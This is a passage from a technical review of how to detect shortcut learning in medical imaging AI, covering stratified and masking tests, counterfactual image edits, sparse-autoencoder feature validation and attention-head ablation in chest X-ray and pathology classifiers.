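In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found such a shortcut in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. A radiologist labelled the test images for chest drains, which were present in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Of the network's positive predictions for collapsed lung, 90% were correct in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

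The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were probably compared against different X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung. If all three AUROCs had been calculated with the same comparison X-rays, the overall figure would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87.

A gap also doesn't prove that the network relies on the cue, because one group may be harder to diagnose. In the same study, a hip fracture classifier found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, with no shortcut involved. Similarly, collapsed lungs without drains may be smaller or fainter on average. Whatever the cause of the gap, untreated patients most need the diagnosis, so the classifier is less useful than its overall score suggests.

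Researchers can also stratify results by diagnosis. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) did this for five models that answer written questions about images. The questions covered seven chest findings, each present in half of the X-rays. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, at 69.8%, compared with 62.0% for Lingshu, but it detected only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu detected 67%. Two other models detected none of them. They also missed all 432 cases in a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, even though some were large. Both models answered "no" to every question about a collapsed lung, so they were not relying on drains, but the test could not show why they failed.

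Stratified tests need many patients. In the worked example, the sensitivity of 30% comes from 6 of 20 patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Adding age or sex to the comparison makes the groups smaller still. Kale and Bajwa had to drop pneumonia from their study because ChestX-ray14 had only five positive cases among men aged 80 or over. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, a study of intensive care X-rays, treats its collapsed-lung results for good and poor images as exploratory because dividing the cases left so few in each group.

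### Hiding the part that matters

A masking test hides the part of the image that a doctor would need. If the classifier still does well, it must be using something else. Researchers have to know where the disease appears, but they don't need a list of possible shortcuts.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on five versions of the images:

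- the full X-ray
- everything except the lungs
- everything outside a rectangle around the lungs
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle

They then tested each network on all five versions. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Sourget and colleagues report that the network trained on full X-rays detected fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of 0.86 when the lungs were hidden and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. With the whole rectangle visible, the AUROC was 0.91.

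These figures suggest a shortcut, but they have other possible explanations. The fluid collects in the space around the lungs, so some of it may remain visible when the mask follows the edge of the lungs closely. The mask's outline also shows the shape of the lungs. And the network was not trained on images of lungs against a black background, so the unfamiliarity of the images could partly explain the 0.47.

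The networks trained with the rectangle hidden avoid most of these problems, because they learned from masked images and the rectangle covers both the outline of the lungs and most of the chest. Their AUROC was still at least 0.85 for fluid and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. Sourget and colleagues also tested a simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam, which scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia. The edges of the images therefore contain more information about the diagnosis than these three facts.

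A radiology resident could not match the networks' performance, identifying only two of 35 findings in X-rays with the lungs or the rectangle hidden. One of the two was an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible. Only one doctor was tested, but the result makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary signs of disease that the masks had failed to cover.

Sourget and colleagues expected these cues to stop working at another hospital. On ChestX-ray14, the networks trained with the rectangle hidden scored 0.52 to 0.58. However, the test images were full X-rays, so both the hospital and the kind of image were new to these networks. The network trained on full X-rays also did worse on ChestX-ray14, with an AUROC of 0.72 for fluid and 0.56 for a collapsed lung.

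A classifier can also pass a masking test and still use the wrong cue, because the test, like a heatmap, shows only which part of the image the classifier uses. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained on images with the disc hidden scored 0.44 to 0.58, close to guessing. With only the disc visible, the score was 0.78, as one would hope. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the score rose to 1. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Doctors instead compare the size of the pale cup inside the disc with that of the whole disc.

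### Changing one thing in the image

A counterfactual image is a copy of a real image edited to change a chosen feature, such as the presence of a drain. Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after the edit avoids a weakness of stratified tests, because both versions show the same patient with the same disease.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used such edits to study classifiers that had seemed very accurate early in the pandemic. Developers had often taken the positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this with 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and negatives from ChestX-ray14. The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

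To find out what separated the two groups, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN). One part of the GAN edits a negative X-ray to look like a positive one, while a second part tries to distinguish the edited images from real positives. Each improves by competing with the other. A third part has to turn the edited X-ray back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The training loss includes

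‖F(G(x)) − x‖

where x is the original X-ray, G makes the edit and F reverses it.

When the GAN added COVID-19 to an image, it made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of the disease. It also often changed the left and right markers and the brightness at the edges of the image. Nobody had to specify these cues in advance. But the edits show how the two groups of images differ, and a classifier may not use every difference. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers' predictions usually changed on the edited images, but this doesn't separate the effect of the lungs from the effect of the markers.

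They therefore edited the suspected cues by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These examples from individual X-rays show that markers and shoulder position can change the prediction, but they don't show how often this happens.

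An external test can miss reliance on chest drains, and it could miss other shortcuts too. In the same study, networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam also worked well at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either feature at those hospitals if it correlated with the disease in the same way.

Newer image generators can make this kind of test routine. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues) uses a diffusion model to add or remove a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker, and automatically measures the effect on the prediction. *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis* (Vigneshwaran, 2025) applies a similar idea to attributes that affect the whole image. Removing signs of the imaging site lowered a disease classifier's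 performance from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing signs of the patient's sex changed it by only 0.004, so the classifier seems to have relied on the site but not on sex.

An image generator can introduce its own shortcuts. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared real chest X-rays with realistic synthetic ones and found that a network could tell them apart by contrast alone. Its AUROC was 0.05, which separates the groups as well as 0.95 but in reverse order. The generated X-rays were entirely synthetic, so the difference may be smaller in an edited copy of a real one. Researchers should still check that an edit with no medical meaning leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their random patches.

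### Whole slides

Tissue slides are harder to edit because the evidence for a diagnosis may be spread across thousands of patches. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) combines an image generator with the SAE approach described earlier. It starts with the patches that the slide classifier weights most heavily and shifts their SAE features towards a pattern associated with the target diagnosis. A diffusion model then generates the corresponding tissue, with neighbouring edits overlapping so that the new tissue joins smoothly. Finally, SCALE runs the classifier on the edited slide.

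Qin and colleagues tested nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides. When they turned normal colon tissue into tumour, the predicted probability of cancer rose almost to 1 after edits to about 6% of the patches. Other changes required editing many more patches. For head and neck tumours, the classifier switched from "no human papillomavirus" to "papillomavirus" only when half of the patches had changed, and the predicted probability of papillomavirus reached only about 0.7 when all of them had.

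Six pathologists also judged 30 of the edited images, with two pathologists per image, without knowing which method had produced them. In 58 of 60 judgements, they found the edited image more typical of the target diagnosis than the original. In 55 of 60 comparisons, they rated SCALE's images as more plausible than the images from two simpler ways of making the same edits. This doesn't show that SCALE's images could pass for real tissue, because the comparison was only with other edited images.

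Qin and colleagues explain how such edits could expose a shortcut. If the prediction changes without any coherent change in the tissue, the classifier may be responding to staining or background texture. If the tissue clearly changes but the prediction does not, the classifier may not be using a sign that pathologists consider decisive. In their results, predictions changed when the tissue did. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because SCALE chooses features that are associated with the target diagnosis, and the edits could also include subtle colour changes that the pathologists did not notice. SCALE also needs the classifier's patch weights and an SAE, so it does not test the classifier purely from outside.

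### Cues that nobody has labelled

Most of these tests work best when researchers already suspect a particular cue. Stratified tests also require knowing which patients have it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to record details such as patient demographics and scanning equipment so that they can score the classifier on each group separately. It notes that results for such groups are an important requirement for FDA approval. But no dataset records everything that might matter. ChestX-ray14, for example, had no labels for chest drains until a radiologist added them.

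That radiologist noticed the problem while reviewing the network's mistakes, many of which involved collapsed lungs without drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this error auditing. It doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts, but someone has to recognise the pattern, and a rare cue may appear in too few mistakes to stand out.

They also tried to automate the search by grouping the collapsed-lung X-rays by the similarity of their embeddings and comparing the groups' error rates. A drain was visible in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the groups would probably notice this quickly. The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal hardware was about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%), even though the classifier recognised the hardware unusually easily. Because the method uses the network's embeddings,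 it also draws on the first view.

Some cues are hard to see even in a side-by-side comparison. Zhang and colleagues studied contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, changed the contrast in a random half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because none of the patients had a disease, the network could learn only the difference in contrast. They trained a second network the same way for sharpness.

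They then used these networks to check collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If a network that uses only contrast can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a classifier could use contrast as a shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection, the AUROC was 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. In three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

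A classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. One trained on X-rays from a single health system, with positives and negatives from the same hospitals and period, scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections. These results are consistent with contrast and sharpness causing the first classifier's failure, although COVIDx may contain other shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues could test for contrast and sharpness only because they already suspected them, and testing any other property would require training a network for it.

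## Does a feature that correlates with a biomarker represent it?

The plasma cell feature in PLUTO and the two hobnail features in PICASSO were named partly because their activations correlate with a measured quantity or a visible tissue pattern. A feature can show such a correlation without representing what it is named after, and the table lists a check for each of the main ways this can happen.

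| Check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Specificity against related biomarkers | The feature follows something that accompanies the biomarker |
| Patient-level statistics | Thousands of patches from a few patients pass for thousands of observations |
| Correction for the number of features searched | The best of many features matches by chance |
| Random-weight baseline | An untrained network would give the same result |
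| Replication in another cohort | The link exists only in one group of patients |
| Stability across training runs | The feature is a product of one SAE's random start |

Researchers have no agreed definition of "represent". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and distinguishes three strengths of the claim that a feature represents it. A feature detects a concept if it is active on every example of it. It separates the concept if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. For example, a feature that is active on every X-ray showing either fluid around the lungs or a pacemaker detects fluid but does not separate it. A feature approximates the concept if the match still holds, within a stated error, for embeddings that no image in the data has produced. This matters when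 images from a new hospital's scanner produce unfamiliar embeddings.

These definitions work better for signs that are either present or absent than for quantities such as cell counts. But they show the limits of correlation, since a feature can have a correlation of 0.70 with plasma cells and still miss many of them, or respond to other things as well.

### Two biomarkers that travel together

Specificity is hardest to establish when two biomarkers usually occur in the same patients. In bowel cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), the genetic trait that MSIntuit predicts. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* explains that the most common BRAF mutation often drives a pathway in which chemical tags spread across the control regions of many genes. If the tags switch off a gene that repairs DNA,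 the tumour develops MSI.

A feature that responds only to MSI can therefore look like a BRAF feature. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI, and that 60 of them have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the other 850. A program that predicts a mutation whenever it detects MSI correctly identifies 60 of the 100 mutated tumours and 810 of the 900 others. Its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.90, so its AUROC is 0.75. Within each group, however, whether patients with MSI or those without, it makes the same prediction for everyone, so its AUROC is 0.5.

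Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues found much the same pattern in real patients (*Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, 2025). They trained one network to predict many genetic alterations from tissue slides of 731 patients and tested it on 645 others. The AUROC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among patients without MSI, AUROCs for gene mutations were only 0.60 to 0.70. One tumour with MSI but no BRAF mutation got a high BRAF score, and its heatmaps for MSI and BRAF highlighted similar areas.

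The network made this mistake even without MSI labels. When Gustav and colleagues left MSI out of the training targets, the AUROC for BRAF barely changed (0.82 instead of 0.83 in one test cohort). MSI can be recognised from the tissue, because tumours with MSI often contain pools of mucus, solid sheets of cancer cells and many lymphocytes. The network may also have learned something specific to BRAF, since an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70 is better than guessing, and the pathology review identified small clusters of cells at the tumour's edge as a possible sign of the mutation. But the evidence for this is weak, because only 39 of the test patients without MSI had a BRAF mutation.

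Gustav and colleagues call the appearance associated with MSI an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder, because the link between MSI and BRAF mutations is biological. It is fair to distinguish this from a confounder such as a hospital's metal token, but the distinction doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment. MSI predicts a response to drugs that remove checks on the immune system, while BRAF mutations are treated with drugs that block the mutated protein's signals. A separate BRAF prediction would be most useful for patients who have only one of the two alterations, but the network gets these patients wrong.

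Dawood, Minhas and colleagues extended the test to 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026). In replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, they report that AUROC for MSI fell substantially when they scored patients with and without BRAF mutations separately, as did AUROC for BRAF when they separated patients by MSI. They found similar declines for other pairs of biomarkers with several kinds of model, including one built on a recent foundation model.

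The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the networks scored just over 80% on certain prediction tasks, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, scored about 75%. A claim that a feature represents a molecular biomarker needs the same comparison, because a feature that predicts the biomarker no better than grade does may simply be a feature for grade.

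The hobnail features need a similar test, because EGFR mutations also tend to accompany one type of lung cancer, and Kim and colleagues report correlations for their whole lung cohort. If the features mainly identify that type, they should no longer predict the mutation when every patient has that type.

### Replication when the cohorts differ

Replication in another cohort is good evidence that a feature represents a biomarker only if the biomarker's correlations with other traits differ there. A feature for MSI would predict BRAF mutations in any hospital where the two occur together. When the correlations do differ, the results can change sharply. Dawood and colleagues trained models to predict TP53 mutations from TCGA slides of endometrial cancer, then tested them on a second dataset, CPTAC. Both models in the table use embeddings from the same foundation model.

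| Model | TCGA, all | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Network predicting several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another TP53 model in the study had an AUROC of 0.70 for high-grade tumours in TCGA but 0.36, worse than guessing, for those in CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in them in CPTAC.

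This explains the drop across all grades better than the drop within high-grade tumours. AUROC compares mutated tumours with unmutated ones, so it doesn't fall just because mutations become rarer. Other differences between the high-grade tumours in the two archives, or a small number of patients, may have contributed to the drop within that group. Either way, a single external AUROC would not have shown how much the prediction depended on grade.

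### Patients and patches

Researchers often calculate correlations over patches or measured spots, but samples from the same patient share a tumour, a stain and a scanner, so they are not independent observations. For example, the gene measurements behind the hobnail features cover thousands of spots but only two patients.

Pooling the spots from both patients can create a correlation that is absent within either patient. Suppose one section is stained more darkly and its tumour happens to make more EGFR transcripts. A feature for dark staining would then correlate with EGFR across all the spots, even if the two were unrelated within each section.

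One remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for each patient and count how many patients have a positive one. If a feature and a gene are unrelated, each patient's correlation has about an even chance of being positive. With two patients, both correlations would be positive about one time in four, whether the sections had 100 spots or 100,000. With five patients, all five would be positive about one time in 32. A claim about patients should be tested across patients, as Kim and colleagues did when they tested the link between the hobnail features and the mutation itself in 530 patients.

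### Searching 10,000 features

The usual significance test for a correlation r among n patients starts by calculating

t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

For the weaker hobnail feature, r = 0.189 and n = 530, so t is about 4.4. If the feature and the mutation were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about once in 77,000 tries (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵). But PICASSO has about 10,000 regularly active features, and with that many tries, such a coincidence becomes fairly likely.

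The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies p by the number of features searched:

| Feature | Correlation | p for one test | p corrected for 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader hobnail feature | 0.189 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |
| Gland-lining feature | 0.330 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The usual cut-off is 0.05, so the first feature fails and the second passes easily. If all 10,000 features were independent noise, the strongest correlation among them would typically be about 0.17 with this many patients. A correlation of 0.189 is only slightly stronger, and a feature would need about 0.197 to pass.

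Full correction is the worst case here. Kim and colleagues chose these two features for their influence on a classifier, not for their correlation with the mutation. If that choice were independent of the patients' mutations, correcting for two tests would be enough, and p for the weaker feature would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. But the classifier had learned from mutation labels in the same archive, so its most influential features were likely to correlate with those labels. The appropriate correction therefore lies between correcting for two tests and full correction. The gland-lining feature remains significant under either, but the broader one needs to be tested in new patients.

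Bonferroni's method is also too strict when features resemble one another, because 10,000 overlapping features give fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a coincidental correlation. A permutation test accounts for this overlap. Researchers shuffle the mutation labels among patients, record the strongest correlation with any feature, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The real correlation passes if it is stronger than 95% of these maxima. Shuffling labels by patient also ensures that all of a patient's patches share a label. Neither correction tests whether a feature is specific to one biomarker. A feature for MSI would still pass both tests as a BRAF feature, because its correlation with BRAF is real.

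### Baselines and BioScore

A random-weight baseline is useful because an SAE can give impressive results on a network that has learned nothing, as Wesp and colleagues found when they reconstructed embeddings from an untrained network. Naming the features does not rule this out. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a language model with random weights, and the explanations of some features still scored highly on an automatic test.

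BioScore, the gene benchmark by Vilars and colleagues, uses a different baseline of three models trained on everyday photographs. It averages the quality of a model's best matches over five groups of cell types, so that the 31 immune types do not dominate. The eight pathology models scored 0.299 to 0.371 and the three photograph models 0.214 to 0.232. Training on tissue helps, but the photograph models still reached more than half the top score. Part of the score must therefore come from general sensitivity to colour and texture, and from choosing the best of 3,000 feature groups.

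Comparison with photograph models helps show which matches depend on pathology training. For pancreatic islets, the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for photograph models, so recognising islets seems to depend on training with tissue images. For T cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Virchow2's correlation of 0.81 with ovarian cancer cells, the benchmark's main example, is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything special about ovarian cancer. Ovarian cancer cells were also among the 25 of 52 cell types that appeared in only one tissue section, so the benchmark cannot show whether matches for these types hold in a second section.

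BioScore's penalty for impurity is a good template for testing specificity, but it covers only other cell types, so a group that also responds to tissue folds or a particular stain would not be penalized for that. The penalty also matters much more for naming features than for ranking models, since the ranking of the 11 models hardly changes without it.

The overall ranking seems robust, since supervised probes ordered about 50 of the 55 pairs of models the same way BioScore did. Agreement was much weaker for individual cell types, with a median rank correlation of 0.33 among the pathology models. BioScore is therefore better evidence of which models represent cells well in general than of which model best represents a given cell type.

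### Features that change between training runs

Vilars and colleagues also retrained each SAE from five random starts. A model's score typically varied by only 0.003 to 0.014 between runs, far less than the average gap of 0.126 between pathology and photograph models. But a score averaged over 52 cell types can stay the same while the features behind it change.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied features in language models, mainly GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starts, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a dictionary vector pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. About 8% of the features were still unstable after ten times the usual amount of training.

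Switching off the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The researchers switched off more unstable features because those are active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments.

The unstable features were not simply noise, because although their individual directions changed between SAEs, they lay in largely the same lower-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They built a 32-dimensional space with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each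 run learns a different set. Closely related tissue appearances, such as degrees of nuclear darkness, might behave the same way, but nobody has shown this in a clinical model.

Most of the stable features disappeared when the model had random weights, so stability distinguished the untrained model from the trained one, while the automatic explanations did not. Stability also depended on the type of SAE, and those with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, but their reconstructions were less accurate.

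That last result may not carry over to images. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used SAEs with an L1 penalty on two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and tested them on everyday photographs. Li asked whether matching features have the same effect on the network's output, which is a stricter test than whether they point in the same direction. The test switches off a feature from one SAE, separately switches off its closest match in another SAE, and compares the two changes in the output. A pair passes if the difference between the changes is at most half the size of the first change.

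| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random dictionary vectors or when Li shuffled the matches, so even 12% is well above chance. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their directions were closely aligned, because features with similar directions can be active on different parts of an image.

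Li's results also make shared subspaces less reassuring. If a second SAE had only divided the same region differently, a combination of its features should often reproduce the effect of a missing one. Weighted sums of all the second SAE's features did so for at most 11 of the hundreds of poorly matched pairs in any setting. The two studies used different kinds of SAE, and a shared region of directions does not guarantee that the features are active on the same images. Still, a researcher who switches off a "chest drain" feature in one SAE can't assume that another SAE has an equivalent. Medical researchers could check for one with little computation, because comparing what the two features add at the layer predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs.

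### Unstable features as measurements

One reply is that instability across training runs matters less for a biomarker than for a theory of the network. Researchers can save the SAE's weights after training, so that the feature always gives the same value for the same image. The cardiothoracic ratio is useful even though nobody thinks it is a natural component of anything. A feature that appears in only one of 100 runs could likewise predict a mutation or a patient's survival. If it does so in new cohorts, within the relevant strata and on different scanners, its absence from the other 99 runs need not concern doctors.

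This seems right, but it supports a narrower claim. Validation would show that the number is a useful measurement, but only for that saved version of the SAE and the foundation model beneath it. It would not show that the network divides tissue into the same categories as the feature. Researchers who try several random starts and keep the best feature must also correct for every feature they searched. With five SAEs of 10,000 features each, they would correct for 50,000 features, and the corrected p for the weaker hobnail correlation would be 0.65.

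Validating a feature also requires patients whose biomarker status is known. Researchers could use the same patients to train a probe, which usually tracks a known target more closely than the feature does. An unstable feature may therefore be most useful for suggesting a pattern to measure, which a probe or a direct count of the cells may then measure better.

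## Does the classifier use what its components encode?

A feature can track a biomarker in every hospital and still have no influence on the diagnosis. To make the difference between encoding and reliance precise, let e be the network's internal representation of an X-ray, Z a sign such as a chest drain, and h the rest of the network, which turns e into a score. The network encodes Z if some probe g predicts Z from e with a smaller average error than the best constant guess c:

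average error of g(e) < average error of c

The network relies on Z if changing only that sign changes the score:

h(e₁) ≠ h(e₀)

Here e₁ and e₀ represent the same patient with and without the drain. Researchers rarely have both versions, so they approximate the missing one.

A successful probe can show that a component encodes a feature, but not that the classifier uses it. Sometimes it doesn't even show encoding, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies its target, as Barez and colleagues warn. A probe for chest drains, for example, could be detecting the collapsed lung that the drains treat.

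### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output, usually with zero or with its average over many images. If the score changes, the classifier may have relied on what the component carried, as when switching off five PICASSO features changed most of the tumour detector's answers. But any damage to a network can change its output, so the test needs a baseline. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes the directions a probe uses. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes its baseline, in which researchers delete the same number of random directions and compare the effects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that amnesic probing showed that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the output. It also says that such interventions should remove all of the targeted information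 and leave unrelated information intact.

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the network into another. Researchers might record the output of one attention head on an X-ray with text in the corner, then insert it while the network processes a copy without the text. If the score moves towards its value for the original X-ray, the head carries something that affects the score.

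The two methods can give different answers when components are redundant. Suppose two heads each output 1 when the text is present and 0 when it is absent:

| What later layers do | Ablate one head, text present | Patch one head, text absent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond if either head outputs 1 | No change | Score changes |
| Respond only if both heads output 1 | Score changes | No change |
| Ignore both heads | No change | No change |

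Ablating one head cannot distinguish redundancy (the first row) from non-use (the last), but patching can.

### An attention head that follows corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for a shortcut component in a ViT-Base network trained on ordinary photographs. They ran it on 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and measured how each of its 144 heads spread the class token's attention over the 196 patches. One measure was entropy, which is 5.28 if a head attends equally to every patch and 0 if it attends to only one. Entropy averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 in the first six layers. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 fell below 3.0, and the lowest was L8H10 (layer 8, head 10), at 2.88. On an X-ray with letters in the top-left corner, L8H10 gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch there. No other head gave any patch more than 12.4% on that image.

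They then divided the average attention per patch in the top-left corner by the average in the centre of the image, where the lungs are. This ratio was above 2, their threshold for spurious attention, in 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%). It averaged 57.5 in those X-rays and 0.77 in the rest.

The ratio overstates the head's focus on the corner. It is so high mainly because the central patches received almost no attention. In the 123 X-rays, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention, roughly three times what they would have received if it were spread evenly.

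The 123 X-rays also had more contrast in that corner, as one would expect from text. To test whether the text drew the head's attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with a plain grey square. Attention to the corner increased, apparently because the square itself stood out. They then used inpainting, which fills an area with texture that matches its surroundings, and attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the centre rose by a factor of 1.52 in the X-rays with spurious attention and stayed about the same in the others (0.99). This is good evidence that something in the corner, probably text, draws the head's attention.

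Similar heads appeared in other networks:

| Network | X-rays | Head | Spurious attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | COVID-19 collection | L8H10 | 62% |
| ViT-Base | ChestX-ray14 | L8H10 | 79% |
| DeiT-Base | COVID-19 collection | L9H2 | 88% |
| ViT-Large | COVID-19 collection | L8H8 | 80% |

Fine-tuning every layer of ViT-Base on 200 X-rays raised the rate only slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, but the increase amounts to two X-rays.

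To test whether head L8H10 affects diagnoses, they switched it off in two independently fine-tuned classifiers. One recognises five categories and was trained on CheXpert, a large public X-ray collection from Stanford, and the other detects pneumonia. In the first classifier, they also switched it off together with the other two low-entropy heads, L7H2 and L9H3. The table gives the share of X-rays whose predicted label changed.

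| Classifier | Heads switched off | Spurious attention | Other X-rays | p for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories | L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five categories | All three | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Switching these heads off did not affect the X-rays with spurious attention more than the others, although it should have if the classifiers relied on the heads to read text.

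### Redundancy or non-use

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the text signal, so removing a few doesn't change the diagnosis. They reject the alternative, that the signal is too weak to matter, because inpainting had confirmed that the signal exists. But inpainting showed only that the text affects the head's attention. The null results would be the same if the text had no effect on the diagnosis.

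The head learned to respond to such corners from photographs, before the network had seen any X-rays. Its presence is therefore not evidence that a classifier has learned to associate a hospital's text with a disease, and its origin gives no reason to prefer redundancy. Muhumuza and Kalenzi do not report whether L8H10 still attends to text in the two classifiers where they switched it off, although their fine-tuning experiment suggests that it would.

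Switching off three heads adds little evidence. Muhumuza and Kalenzi treat L7H2 and L9H3 as carrying the text signal, but they selected these heads for low entropy, not for attention to the corner. Neither head gave any patch more than about 9% of its attention, which they call comparable to many unfocused heads. The experiment may therefore have removed one head that carries the text signal and two unrelated ones. The samples are also small. For L8H10 in the five-category classifier, 4.9% and 5.2% represent 6 of 123 X-rays and 4 of 77, so the true difference could plausibly be about six percentage points in either direction.

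Removing more heads might not settle the question. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends intervening on several directions when intervening on one gives a null result. In one of its models, however, even the wider intervention had no selective effect, which the paper attributes to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities. Similarly, switching off three heads instead of one changed more predictions overall, but no more in the X-rays with spurious attention than in the others.

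A better experiment would first test whether text in an X-ray changes the diagnosis. Researchers would remove the text from X-rays that have it, add text to those that lack it, and compare a fine-tuned classifier's diagnoses before and after, using edits of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control. The image generator that Weng and colleagues built to add and remove shortcuts could be adapted for this. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the classifier would not be using the text, which would explain why the ablations had no effect. If they changed, the classifier would be relying on the text, and researchers could patch heads from the runs with text into the runs without it to find which heads carry the information about the text. They should also run the whole procedure on a classifier trained on data where the text predicts the diagnosis, to confirm that it can detect reliance.

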